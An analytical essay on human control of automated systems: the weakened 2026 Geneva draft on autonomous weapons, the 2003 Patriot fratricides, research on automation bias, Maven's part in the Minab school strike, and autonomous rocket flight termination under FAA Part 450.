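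UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI* repeats the claim about verification but relies on the same Post story, so it adds no independent support. The December draft has no verification clause. Its nearest equivalent has a human assess the legal obligations, particularly regarding the effects of selecting and engaging targets. Either the verification clause entered the text during 2026, or the Post's sources were describing a broader passage. The evidence is better for the removal of "predictable" and "reliable", which both accounts report.

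A week later, Austria complained that "a few delegations" had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute, but it did not name them. Olivia Le Poidevin reported for Reuters that the United States had formally asked at least six countries to back its position on the draft. One diplomat took this as a sign that the United States wanted consensus, though it could have wanted both consensus and a weaker text.

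### One strike, with and without the deleted words

Suppose an army has the radar-hunting munition. At two o'clock a commander releases it to search a marked area for two hours. At twenty past three it finds a truck-mounted radar beside a provincial airstrip and scores it as an 88 per cent match for the air-defence model it is hunting, above the 85 per cent threshold its engineers set for attack. The radar actually guides medical flights, and two technicians are inside the truck.

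If a person has to verify the target, an operator looks at the picture at twenty past three and decides whether to strike. Without that requirement, a commander made the last human decision at two o'clock, when he chose a type of radar and an area. He had never seen the truck. His army may still choose to employ an operator. The record is mixed on whether operators catch such mistakes. States developing these weapons had an obvious reason to resist the clause, since it would have ruled out autonomous engagement of any target it covered.

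The word "predictable" matters mostly to the commander at two o'clock. If the text included it, he could insist on knowing how the software behaves near civilian radars, and the testers would have to tell him. According to in den Bosch's summary, the adopted text still requires that people can understand the weapon's use and its anticipated effects. A ban on using a weapon whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit also seems to remain. But a weapon's effects are not quite the same as its functioning. On a lenient reading, the commander could meet the requirement by knowing that the munition will hit one vehicle inside the box with a small warhead, even if he doesn't know which of two radars it will hit.

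Reliability is different from predictability. If tests showed that the munition confused the two kinds of radar once in every forty encounters, the commander could predict the error rate quite well, but somebody would still have to decide whether it was acceptable. If the text does not mention reliability, that person is whoever wrote the purchase specification or set the threshold at 85. The December draft would have covered them, because it applied its rules to design and development as well as use. A government lawyer may still object during the legal review, but only if told about the threshold.

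The December draft asked for "due regard for ethical considerations" in the human assessment. That clause would have mattered if the radar had been real. Proportionality weighs harm to civilians, so the law of war does not require a commander to spare a crew of frightened conscripts, even if their radar hardly matters any more. Without the clause, the commander may choose whether to spare them.

After the strike, an investigator wants the decision record. The words "traceable" and "explainable" would have given her grounds to demand one. Without them, she may find only a score of 88, with no record of how the software calculated it, which makes it hard to tell whether the engineers, the testers or the commander made the mistake.

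The technicians' families get little from any version. The December draft has no clause on compensating victims, and neither in den Bosch's summary nor Human Rights Watch's account of the September text mentions one. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions makes a state that violates it liable to pay compensation if the case demands. But governments normally pursue such claims against each other, and a claim requires a violation. If the commander took every feasible precaution and the munition still erred, there may have been no violation.

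### Is the existing law enough?

The United States argues that the law of war already governs these weapons, and Russia, India and Turkey take a similar view, according to Le Poidevin. At the September preparatory meeting, Russia said it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and expected autonomous weapons to reduce some of the harm of war. It called human control important but wanted each state to choose its own forms and methods. In 2021 the US delegation preferred a non-binding text, saying it would help clarify what international law requires and promote responsible behaviour (quoted in Stern).

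Much of this argument is right. If the commander knew that the airstrip used a similar radar and released the munition without checking, he probably broke the existing rules on precaution, and no new treaty is needed to prohibit that. A general rule also has the advantage of not going out of date when the technology changes.

It is much weaker on when a person has to decide. The law demands feasible precautions, but states disagree about whether one judgment in advance is enough or somebody must make another later. In 2025, the chair asked whether people could exercise control indirectly, before the system selects and engages a target, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. Turkey answered in September 2026 that "control and human judgment" sets no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control. Austria warned against "a myriad of national approaches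 and interpretations". Two armies could each follow the same law as they understand it and leave the decision to different people.

The deletions themselves are awkward for the American position. If "predictable" and "reliable" only restate the law, keeping them should have cost nothing, and if they add to it, then the law does not yet require them. Opponents have a decent reply, which is that the words have no settled legal meaning and that lawyers might later cite them as evidence of custom. Turkey guarded against exactly that when it said that joining the consensus did not mean accepting the text as customary law. But this is a reason to define the words, as in den Bosch tried to, and it doesn't show that existing law covers the same ground without them. The Convention's own history also counts against the argument. General rules already applied to mines and blinding lasers when states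 wrote protocols on them. (One could answer that autonomy is a function found in many weapons, some of them purely defensive, and so harder to write a protocol about.)

Some proposals clearly go beyond existing law. The ICRC (2026) wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people directly, although the law lets soldiers attack enemy combatants. It would restrict other autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks and military radars, but not a bridge that an army happens to be using. It argues that these weapons can be unpredictable in a way that a bullet is not, and that machines should never make life-and-death decisions. Stop Killer Robots (2026), an international coalition of campaign groups, also wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, and would prohibit systems that humans cannot meaningfully control. Neither ban would clearly have saved the technicians,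 since the munition was searching for a military radar, so their safety would have depended on the provisions about testing and reliability.

### The November conference

Support for negotiations grew through the year. Stop Killer Robots counted over 70 states in favor in August, 66 of them parties to the Convention. By September, Human Rights Watch counted 76, including 70 parties, a majority of the membership. In October, 163 states in the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, backed a resolution calling for the negotiation of an instrument, according to Anews. The previous year's resolution had only urged the Convention's parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiation", according to Stop Killer Robots (2025).

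General Assembly resolutions do not bind states, but the votes show which states object. In December 2024, only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against a resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Fakti. Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that by 2025 the United States was also voting against resolutions on military AI.

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed treaty negotiations to be completed within a year, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, which also relays reporting from The Guardian. Diplomats told The Guardian that Russia stalled deliberately, whereas the Americans sought a statement that everyone could accept. The US delegation said that Presidents Trump and Xi had discussed the need for human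 control over autonomous weapons, but it would not commit to a binding treaty. Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also preferred a non-binding agreement, while China and Iran said they supported a protocol or would at least accept one.

On 21 November, the conference gave the expert group two more years. By 2028 the group is to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol or something weaker. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the conference president, Julien Thoni, said that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate". The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but allowed that the glass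 might be half empty. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate", and the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

The parties had already used the verb "elaborate" in the group's 2021 mandate, but for "possible measures" rather than an instrument. An instrument is more definite, so the new mandate is an advance, though a small one for five years' work. But the consensus rule has not changed, and any government that insisted on deletions in September can do so again in 2028.

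Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one outside the Convention. Stop Killer Robots has named the General Assembly as a possible forum, where a majority can start negotiations. In 2021, Human Rights Watch pointed to the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions, which states also negotiated outside the Convention. A treaty made either way could include all the deleted words, but it would not bind the United States or Russia unless they joined.

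## Approving what the machine proposes: Patriot in 2003 and Maven in 2026

The verification clause that was reportedly dropped from the Geneva text would have had a person check the software's choice of target before a strike. How much that check adds depends on whether the person would probably catch the software's mistakes. An officer who may refuse a target and must answer for approving it formally makes the decision, but may still approve every bad target because nothing on the screen gives a reason to refuse, or because instructors taught the officer not to look for one.

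Air-defence crews have lived with this problem for decades, since an incoming missile leaves them little time to think.

### One minute over Kuwait

Patriot is a US Army system of radars, control stations and launchers that shoots down aircraft and missiles. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes its semi-automatic mode, which keeps a human in the loop, and its automatic mode, which leaves the human on the loop, able only to stop a shot. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, has worked with such systems for more than 35 years and says he has grown less optimistic about automation over that time.

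During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries were there to stop ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, they had no general air-defence role but could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

In the early hours of 23 March, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. As it began its descent, Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry. The computer's criteria were based on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide and were broad enough to fit a descending jet. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

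The crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile on their screen, coming directly towards them. They sent an IFF ("identification friend or foe") query, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The battery had also never loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted query that all coalition aircraft could answer. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it reached battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and lacked wider information about which aircraft were flying where.

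The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. Their instructors had trained them "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and had focused on generic threats rather than on spotting false alarms. They fired, and the missile killed both airmen. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

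The British summary does not specify which mode the battery was in, but it treats the launch as the crew's own act. If we assume, then, that a human was in the loop, the crew had the authority to hold fire and a little time to use it, but no evidence from outside the machine. They repeated the IFF query and got no reply, but this was a weaker check than it looked because the computer had already counted a missing reply as one sign of a hostile missile.

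US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within existing rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder. The British inquiry agreed that the crew had obeyed the rules of engagement, but it listed those rules, the classification criteria and the training among eight contributory factors. By that account, the people who set the criteria and taught crews to act on them at once had made much of the decision to shoot.

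### The second look

After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. Hawley reports that they had the batteries put their launchers on standby while leaving the software in automatic mode. Patriot could still track and choose targets, but could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to "ready".

On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic-missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare for a possible shot. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. As the interceptor approached the expected intercept point, its onboard seeker searched for the ballistic missile. There was no missile, and the seeker found a US Navy F/A-18, whose pilot was killed.

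Hawley describes ballistic-missile engagements in general as too complex and too short for a person to take part in directly, but he does not say how many seconds the director had. He also doubts that the launch crew knew for certain that they had hit an aircraft.

The missile would not have been fired without the director's order, but the director meant only to get the batteries ready, and the software was set to fire once they were ready. Hawley thinks the director either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. Patriot allows operators to abort a missile in flight, and an Army board nevertheless recommended a reprimand for failing to do so. Hawley considers that unfair and an obvious case of hindsight bias. He seems right about the launch, at least, since a commander who does not know that an order will fire a missile has not decided to fire one. The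 failure to abort is harder for outsiders to judge, because the board believed there was enough evidence at the time to stop the missile, and Hawley does not describe that evidence.

The Defense Science Board did not regard Patriot as a failure. The batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, with eight successes and one probable success. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, which the board put at roughly 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft, or one for about every 20,500 sorties. That rate would look excellent in most tests, but it also meant that two of Patriot's eleven engagements brought down friendly aircraft. The board wrote that the operating protocol was "largely automatic", a design suited to heavy missile attack but poorly suited to airspace crowded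 with friendly aircraft.

### What changed afterwards

After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force, which has operational control of Patriot units, took away their authority to fire, even in self-defence. They then needed specific permission for each shot. A ballistic missile often arrives before permission can be given, so the restriction largely took Patriot out of the war. No more Iraqi missiles came. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in force.

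The Defense Science Board called for more operator involvement, supported by new software, displays and training. It also called for repairs to the encrypted IFF system, which had performed badly in exercises for years. British commanders recommended an IFF check with a controller after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. The Ministry of Defence was carrying out these recommendations in 2004.

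The Army added oversight to its chain of engagement decisions and began training crews on incidents like those of 2003, including teaching them how to query the system's classifications. Hawley thinks the most important change was the Army's acceptance that Patriot can be wrong. But the Army did not lengthen training by much, crews still moved on before they became proficient, and the same kinds of error still appeared in operational tests, especially when something unexpected happened.

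He had warned the Army about this in 1992. Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there would be few friendly aircraft to hit. Early guidance told Patriot crews not to use it. Automatic mode let crews engage Iraqi Scuds in the 1991 Gulf War, and afterwards the Army came to rely on it while also reducing the experience and training of its crews. *Machine Failing* (2024) looks at earlier causes and treats the Patriot shootdowns as a case of flawed software development and procurement. The two explanations are broadly compatible, since an all-or-nothing mode gives operators few chances to intervene and poorly trained operators will make little use of them.

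US rules already required "positive human control" over such systems. In Hawley's experience, nobody defined the phrase clearly, and developers would claim to have met the requirement with little more than "a warm body at the system's control station". He argues that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated, whatever mode it is set to.

### Experiments on automation bias

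Automation bias is undue reliance on a machine's advice. It can lead people to follow wrong advice despite having better evidence, which psychologists call an error of commission. It can also lead them to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, which is an error of omission.

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports an experiment in which 80 students monitored gauges in a simple flight simulator. Some of them also had an automated aid that was usually, but not always, right. The gauges were always right, and the students knew this. When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without one. When the aid recommended a wrong action that the gauges contradicted, about 65 per cent of responses followed the aid.

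*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024) reports two experiments that used a task closer to targeting. More than 500 people looked at briefly flashed images, judged whether a target was an enemy or a civilian, and chose whether to fire. A robot then gave a randomly generated opinion. When the robot disagreed, people reversed their judgement in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70 to about 50 per cent.

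In the largest study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, and Lauren Kahn asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. After participants made a first choice, some received a suggestion from a human analyst or an AI system, described as either more or less competent. Participants could then switch their answers. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. Task difficulty and general trust in AI also affected how often people switched.

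A small trial from 2025, however, suggests that education may not cure automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports on 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a course on using AI. One group received chatbot advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases and scored about 73 per cent on diagnostic reasoning, while the group with error-free advice scored about 85 per cent.

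None of the people in these experiments were soldiers on duty, and the machines erred far more often than any army would tolerate. It is unclear which way these differences skew the results. Soldiers have more training and more at stake than students, which should help them. But they may work for months without seeing an error, and Hawley found that a long run of success makes people complacent. The general who asked for his help in 2004 described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

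Following a machine is also often sensible. Suppose an officer working alone would classify 70 of 100 targets correctly, and the software 90. An officer who always accepts the software's answer makes 10 mistakes instead of 30, and one who overrules it at random does worse. But an officer who always accepts catches none of the software's 10 mistakes. To catch them, an approver usually needs information that the software did not have or did not use, and the Patriot crew had almost none.

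### How Maven proposes a target

The Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir, is the US military's main software platform for intelligence and targeting. It does not fire anything. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how it gets from sensor data to a proposed strike.

Maven gathers data such as satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents. Central Command's version drew on 179 sources in 2024. Computer-vision models search the images for objects that resemble targets and mark each one with a yellow box on the user's screen. An analyst can confirm or correct the label. If a user selects the object as a target, an algorithm proposes aircraft or other weapons that could hit it, ranked by factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen.

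Maven also uses large language models, which were versions of Anthropic's Claude until the Pentagon's dispute with the company. Users can question them in ordinary language and ask for patterns across thousands of detections. Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that commanders can have the combined system list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. After a strike, it can process the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

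In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a celebrated targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war, with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded the project, told an interviewer that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time assembling data and 3 per cent analysing it. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions without sacrificing rigour. That could be true if an office spends the saved time on analysis, but if it processes more targets instead, or cuts its staff to 20, there is no particular reason to expect better judgments.

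People still approve each target. Under US doctrine, it passes through intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeteers, lawyers, commanders and launch crews, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), and Maven now sits between the first intelligence inputs and the later reviews. This process involves more people than the Patriot control station did, and they normally have more than a minute to decide. But several of them may be looking at the same record in the same software, so if the record is wrong, six approvals may protect against the error no better than one.

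### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. CSIS and the Los Angeles Times report that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* attributes the figure to Central Command. The Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* gives the 1,000 figure for the first week, which is hard to reconcile with the other accounts. Defence officials later said forces had used Maven to identify and strike more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours, according to UA.News' *US Marine Corps opens Maven to all units*, citing Defense News. By 8 April the White House count had passed 13,000 in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

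A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but more than one team would have been at work, so each would have had longer per target. The Pentagon has not published the number of teams. As an illustration, if the targets were shared evenly, five teams would each have had about 7 minutes per target, 20 teams about 29 minutes, and 100 teams nearly two and a half hours.

Even with that number, the arithmetic would show how fast missiles and bombs arrived, not how long anyone spent on approval. Planners can review a fixed building weeks before a war and strike it in the first hour. The figure also doesn't show how many of the targets came from Maven. The Washington Examiner quotes a Washington Post report that Maven and Claude suggested "hundreds of targets", so people may have chosen many of the others by older methods. A count of strikes also leaves out the targets that people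 rejected, and the rejection rate would be far more informative. If reviewers turned down one proposal in five, they were clearly exercising some judgment, but one in a thousand would mean either that the proposals were excellent or that hardly anyone was checking them.

More direct evidence that reviewers were hurried comes from people involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry into one of that day's strikes. They told the Los Angeles Times that the administration's demand for an overwhelming first assault had left less time to finalise targets. Preparing lists of proposed targets took several minutes with Maven, compared with hours of staff work in earlier conflicts.

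### The school in Minab

One of the day's targets was the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab, in southern Iran. Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit it during lessons. The Los Angeles Times reports more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children. WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026), an NPR interview, cites at least 156 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers, and Klare gives over 170.

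The building stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval compound. By 2017 walls and separate entrances divided it from the base, and a commercial satellite image from 2018 shows painted walls and a football pitch. Officials involved in the inquiry told the Los Angeles Times that some US intelligence analysts had noticed the changes. Bloomberg had reported in June that one analyst detected changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. That database still classed the site as military. ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026), relaying the New York Times, adds that Central Command created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data.

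The old classification then went into Maven with other potential targets, and Maven included the school among its recommended targets for the first day. The school passed through the remaining reviews, but no specialist in civilian harm looked at it. Defense Secretary Hegseth had cut the civilian harm teams by roughly 90 per cent, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. A review by these specialists was usual but not required, and the officials were unsure whether it would have raised doubts about the site.

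How much of this was the fault of AI? The evidence supports some claims much better than others.

- That the United States used Maven to choose targets in this campaign is well established. Senior officials have said so publicly.
- That a preliminary Pentagon inquiry found US forces responsible is also well supported, since NPR confirmed it separately. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility.
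- That the school passed through Maven and became a recommended target rests on unnamed officials involved in the inquiry. So does the claim that some staff relied too much on the software and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. The same Bloomberg investigation lies behind several of the press reports, including the Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, so they do not confirm one another.
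- That Maven malfunctioned is an allegation without public evidence. Palantir denies that its software was at fault and says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it.
- That an AI model looked at an image of the school and mistook it for a barracks is not something the investigators have claimed at all. The wrong label was years old.

According to Klare, officials told the New York Times in March that the cause was probably human error, not new technology. David Petraeus, a retired general and former CIA director, said something similar in NDTV's *'Human Pulled The Trigger, Machine Helped'*, that a person decided with help from AI. This is probably true, but it does not answer the complaint about over-reliance. A person made the wrong entry or failed to update it, and other people later trusted software to catch the mistake. If the officials' account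 is accurate, the second failure closely resembles the errors of omission in the flight simulator. Staff took the lack of a warning as a sign that the file was in order, although Maven does not seem to have been built to give one.

The approvers at Minab were hardly deciding whether to strike a school, if the test is whether a wrong proposal would have been caught. They were approving an attack on a naval facility that no longer existed at that spot. That does not excuse them, because their target, unlike the Patriot crew's, could not move, and a recent photograph would have shown the pitch and the painted walls. A UN fact-finding mission reported in September that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target, and that the failure "went beyond negligence". It found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The report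 is not binding on any court, and the Pentagon declined to comment on it.

No one has yet been held publicly accountable for the strike. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that the internal report had been nearly complete for months and that Hegseth's advisers wanted to hold it until after the elections. Bills in both houses of Congress would force its release, but news searches covering November found no sign that it had been released. The journalist Jeremy Scahill told NPR that the United States had announced no compensation for the families.

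### Could machines reduce civilian harm?

People make serious targeting mistakes without AI. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all seemed to confirm an enemy position, so he authorised fire, and two Rangers were wounded. He thinks software that compared the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. He still wants a person to decide in close ground combat, where soldiers have to infer what people intend. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or over open ocean.

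A machine might have caught the error at Minab. The evidence was visible from space and the 2019 note already existed, but nobody had connected the note to the targeting file. Searching every file for such conflicts is tedious, and people skip it when they are short of time. Targeting experts quoted in the Bloomberg report carried by NDTV suggest automatically checking the files against public sources such as Google Maps and sending any anomaly to a person for review. Since the strike, Palantir has added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and looks for reasons to disqualify it. One unnamed person familiar with the work said the function has already caught some anomalies, but did not say how many or how serious they were.

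Despite his criticism, Hawley supports near-autonomous operation when many ballistic missiles are incoming at once, because operators who insist on handling each one may be overwhelmed and let some through, and those missiles could kill civilians too.

The record so far is less favourable. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), published by Airwars, a group that monitors civilian casualties, analysed US strikes in Somalia during the military's early experiments with AI. It found no evidence that the technology had reduced harm, and reports that civilian harm rose after its introduction. This does not establish that AI caused the rise, since the pace and aims of a campaign can change for other reasons, and Maven has changed a great deal since then. But it puts the burden of proof on those who claim a benefit. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor (2026),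 in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that commanders currently use these systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible. The same software could be set up to find schools, but that does not mean it will necessarily reduce harm when it is set up to find targets.

A checking function would bring its own risk of automation bias, because reviewers who are used to warnings may treat a file without one as safe. A school too new to appear on any map would produce no warning. An army could reduce that risk by requiring someone to examine a recent image of every fixed target before seeing the software's result, and by recording who did it. For 1,000 targets at 15 minutes each, that would take 250 hours, or about 31 people working an eight-hour shift, while Central Command had one person left on its civilian-harm team.

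## Rockets that destroy themselves: automated flight termination

A rocket veering towards a town leaves no time for lengthy review. For most of the space age, a range safety officer watched the rocket's track and decided whether to use a switch that could destroy it. Since 2017, launch companies have been handing that job to software on the rocket, often with nobody able to approve or veto what it does. The change drew little public protest, although the same software would cause an outcry if it picked targets.

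### From the officer's switch to a box on board

Paul Schweiger, of the hardware maker PacSci EMC, describes the older arrangement. If the rocket crossed a limit line, the officer sent a terminate command from ground transmitters to a receiver on board. Analysts had drawn the lines before launch, so the officer was mostly executing a rule, with some discretion when a rocket behaved oddly.

The automated flight termination system weighs less than three pounds, according to NASA's 2019 slides, *Autonomous Flight Termination System (AFTS)*. It gets its position and velocity from satellite navigation and inertial sensors, which measure the rocket's motion directly, and it works independently of the computers that steer the rocket. Redundant processors compare the data with rules that people loaded before launch. If the rocket breaks a rule, the system cuts the engines or fires explosive charges.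 The US government wrote and owns the core software, and each mission adds its own file of rules.

According to Tech Briefs, the automated system uses types of rules modeled on those human officers already used. *Autonomous Flight Safety System (AFSS)* (Simpson, Bull and Zoerner, 2007) describes a system in which local range safety authorities write the rules for each mission.

They also tested it for years before relying on it. Rocket Lab's Electron carried the box on four flights in "shadow mode", in which it evaluated the rules but could not destroy the rocket. Rocket Lab first flew with a fully autonomous system in December 2019, becoming one of only three US launch companies to do so, according to SatNews' *A First for Rocket Lab with their Recent Running Out Of Fingers* (2019).

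Early tests exposed mistakes that no officer can correct in flight. On a small research rocket described in NASA's *KSC Technology Development and Application 2006-2007*, a navigation fault made one processor misregister the first stage's burnout and the second stage's ignition. The software had also been set to count time from second-stage ignition instead of from launch, so it read its moving limits from the wrong place in the table.

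### A rocket crosses a line

The most important variable is the instantaneous impact point, the place where the rocket would come down if its thrust stopped now. This point can move much faster than the rocket.

Suppose a rocket is flying east over the sea, with an inhabited coast 60 km north of its planned track. It is 30 km up, climbing at 900 metres per second. If its engines stopped, it would fall into the sea about 212 seconds later, ignoring air resistance and the Earth's curvature. Every metre per second of northward speed therefore shifts the impact point about 212 metres north.

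Now an engine nozzle jams and pushes the rocket sideways, adding 20 metres per second of northward speed each second. The impact point starts moving north at more than 4 km per second. After about nine seconds, the impact point is 40 km north of the planned track, but the rocket has strayed less than one kilometre, which someone watching from the beach might not notice.

The position of the limit line depends on how far debris could spread and how quickly thrust ends after a violation. Suppose the debris could spread 15 km and the onboard system takes one second to end thrust. The impact point moves another 4.4 km in that second, so a line 40 km from the track just keeps the debris off the coast. NASA estimates that removing the human officer saves three to five seconds. If an officer took four seconds longer than the onboard system, the line would have to be about 22 km from the track, and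 the officer would have to destroy some rockets that might still have recovered. A faster response therefore protects the mission as well as the public, which helps explain why launch companies wanted the change.

Human officers are not always slower than automated systems. *Flight Abort Rule Development* (2021), guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration, which licenses commercial launches, notes that some officers train to act before a violation. The guidance also allows an officer to end an erratic flight based on data that no numerical rule covers, but it describes good quantitative rules as far more reliable than such judgment.

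### What the rules have to settle in advance

Some rockets must cross inhabited land to reach orbit, so a single boundary line is not enough. Their rules also include gates, which a rocket may pass only if its position, engine pressure or other critical readings are within an expected range. Otherwise the system ends the flight before the rocket reaches the people beyond the gate.

If a failing rocket is already above a city, destroying it could be worse than letting it fly on. US rules require abort limits to be set so that no abort would raise the collective risk to the public. People therefore have to calculate, months before launch, when the software should not destroy a failing rocket.

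Lost tracking data is harder to handle, because the rocket may be out of control or flying perfectly with a broken sensor. The FAA's method starts a countdown whose length depends on the rocket's state when the data stopped. If the data does not return before the countdown ends, the system aborts. Analysts must make the countdown long enough to outlast ordinary dropouts but short enough that the rocket cannot reach a limit while the data is missing.

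The guidance excludes people on board from these risk calculations because its purpose is to protect the public. Engineers may delay termination so that a crew capsule can escape first, but they must account for the full delay when calculating where the line lies.

### Who decides under Part 450

In the US, Part 450 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations has governed all FAA launch licensing since March 2026, according to FAA (2026). It divides the work between the regulator and the operator, the company that holds the licence.

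The FAA sets the acceptable risk. Under eCFR's *Safety Requirements*, a launch may expose the public as a whole to no more than 1 expected casualty per 10,000 launches, and any individual to no more than a one-in-a-million chance of becoming a casualty. The operator, not the FAA, derives the limits and abort rules that keep its rocket within those figures. It submits its methods and numbers with its application, and the FAA decides whether to issue the licence.

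The more harm a failure could do, the more reliable the termination system must be. That harm is measured by "conditional expected casualties", the number of casualties expected if a particular failure happens. If the number is above 0.01, the operator needs what Federal Register (2025) calls a highly reliable system, with a design reliability of 0.999 at 95 per cent confidence. Showing this by trials alone would take roughly 3,000 successes in a row, so in practice the operator has to combine tests with engineering analysis.

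A team independent of the developers must test safety-critical software, and nobody may approve their own work. The operator must document which versions flew, record the safety-critical communication channels during the countdown, and track the rocket's position and velocity throughout the flight. Together these records come close to a decision record, and they are more than the imagined satellite company kept about its hospital.

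Each launch has a mission director, who gives final approval to proceed, and a safety official with direct access to the director. The director must ensure that every concern the official raises is addressed. The operator must also specify who may order a hold or an abort. But the ground part of the safety system is optional. Without a command link, no one can override the system after lift-off, and NASA's list of the remaining human tasks has nothing between clearing the launch and announcing and investigating a mishap.

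The risk ceiling applies to each launch separately and does not cap the total risk, which matters more as launches multiply. AVweb's *FAA Announces New Commercial Space Rules* reports that the FAA expects 10,000 licensed launches and reentries a year by 2035. If every one reached the ceiling, the public could expect about one casualty a year, though most would probably fall well below it.

In November 2026 the FAA also proposed changing the abort rules. The proposal would clarify when an operator must abort and let operators switch the abort system off and on again during certain phases of flight. According to *Cleared For Takeoff* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley, comments were due on 9 December and a broader overhaul is planned for 2027.

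### Starship's forty seconds

SpaceX first relied on an autonomous flight termination system operationally on 19 February 2017, when a Falcon 9 carried cargo towards the International Space Station from Florida. The rocket flew normally, so the system did not have to destroy it.

Automated flight termination was slow to destroy the first full Starship, launched from Texas on 20 April 2023. Several engines failed, and the rocket lost steering and began to tumble. SpaceX said the onboard system issued the destruct command and the charges fired. But the rocket stayed in one piece for about 40 seconds, by Elon Musk's estimate, before it broke up over the Gulf of Mexico.

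The software had apparently applied its rule correctly, but the charges were too weak to destroy the vehicle in time. A range officer pressing a switch would have faced the same delay. In the example above, the impact point was moving at 4.4 km per second, so a 40-second delay would have carried it well past the coast if the engines had kept pushing in the same direction.

The FAA kept Starship grounded while SpaceX led a mishap investigation under FAA oversight. This is normal under Part 450, which has operators investigate their own accidents and report the causes. When the FAA closed the case in September 2023, it listed 63 corrective actions, including more analysis and testing of the safety system. It also required a modified licence before the next flight. The FAA's power to refuse that flight gave it leverage, because SpaceX badly wanted to fly, and this partly offsets the concern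 about a company investigating itself.

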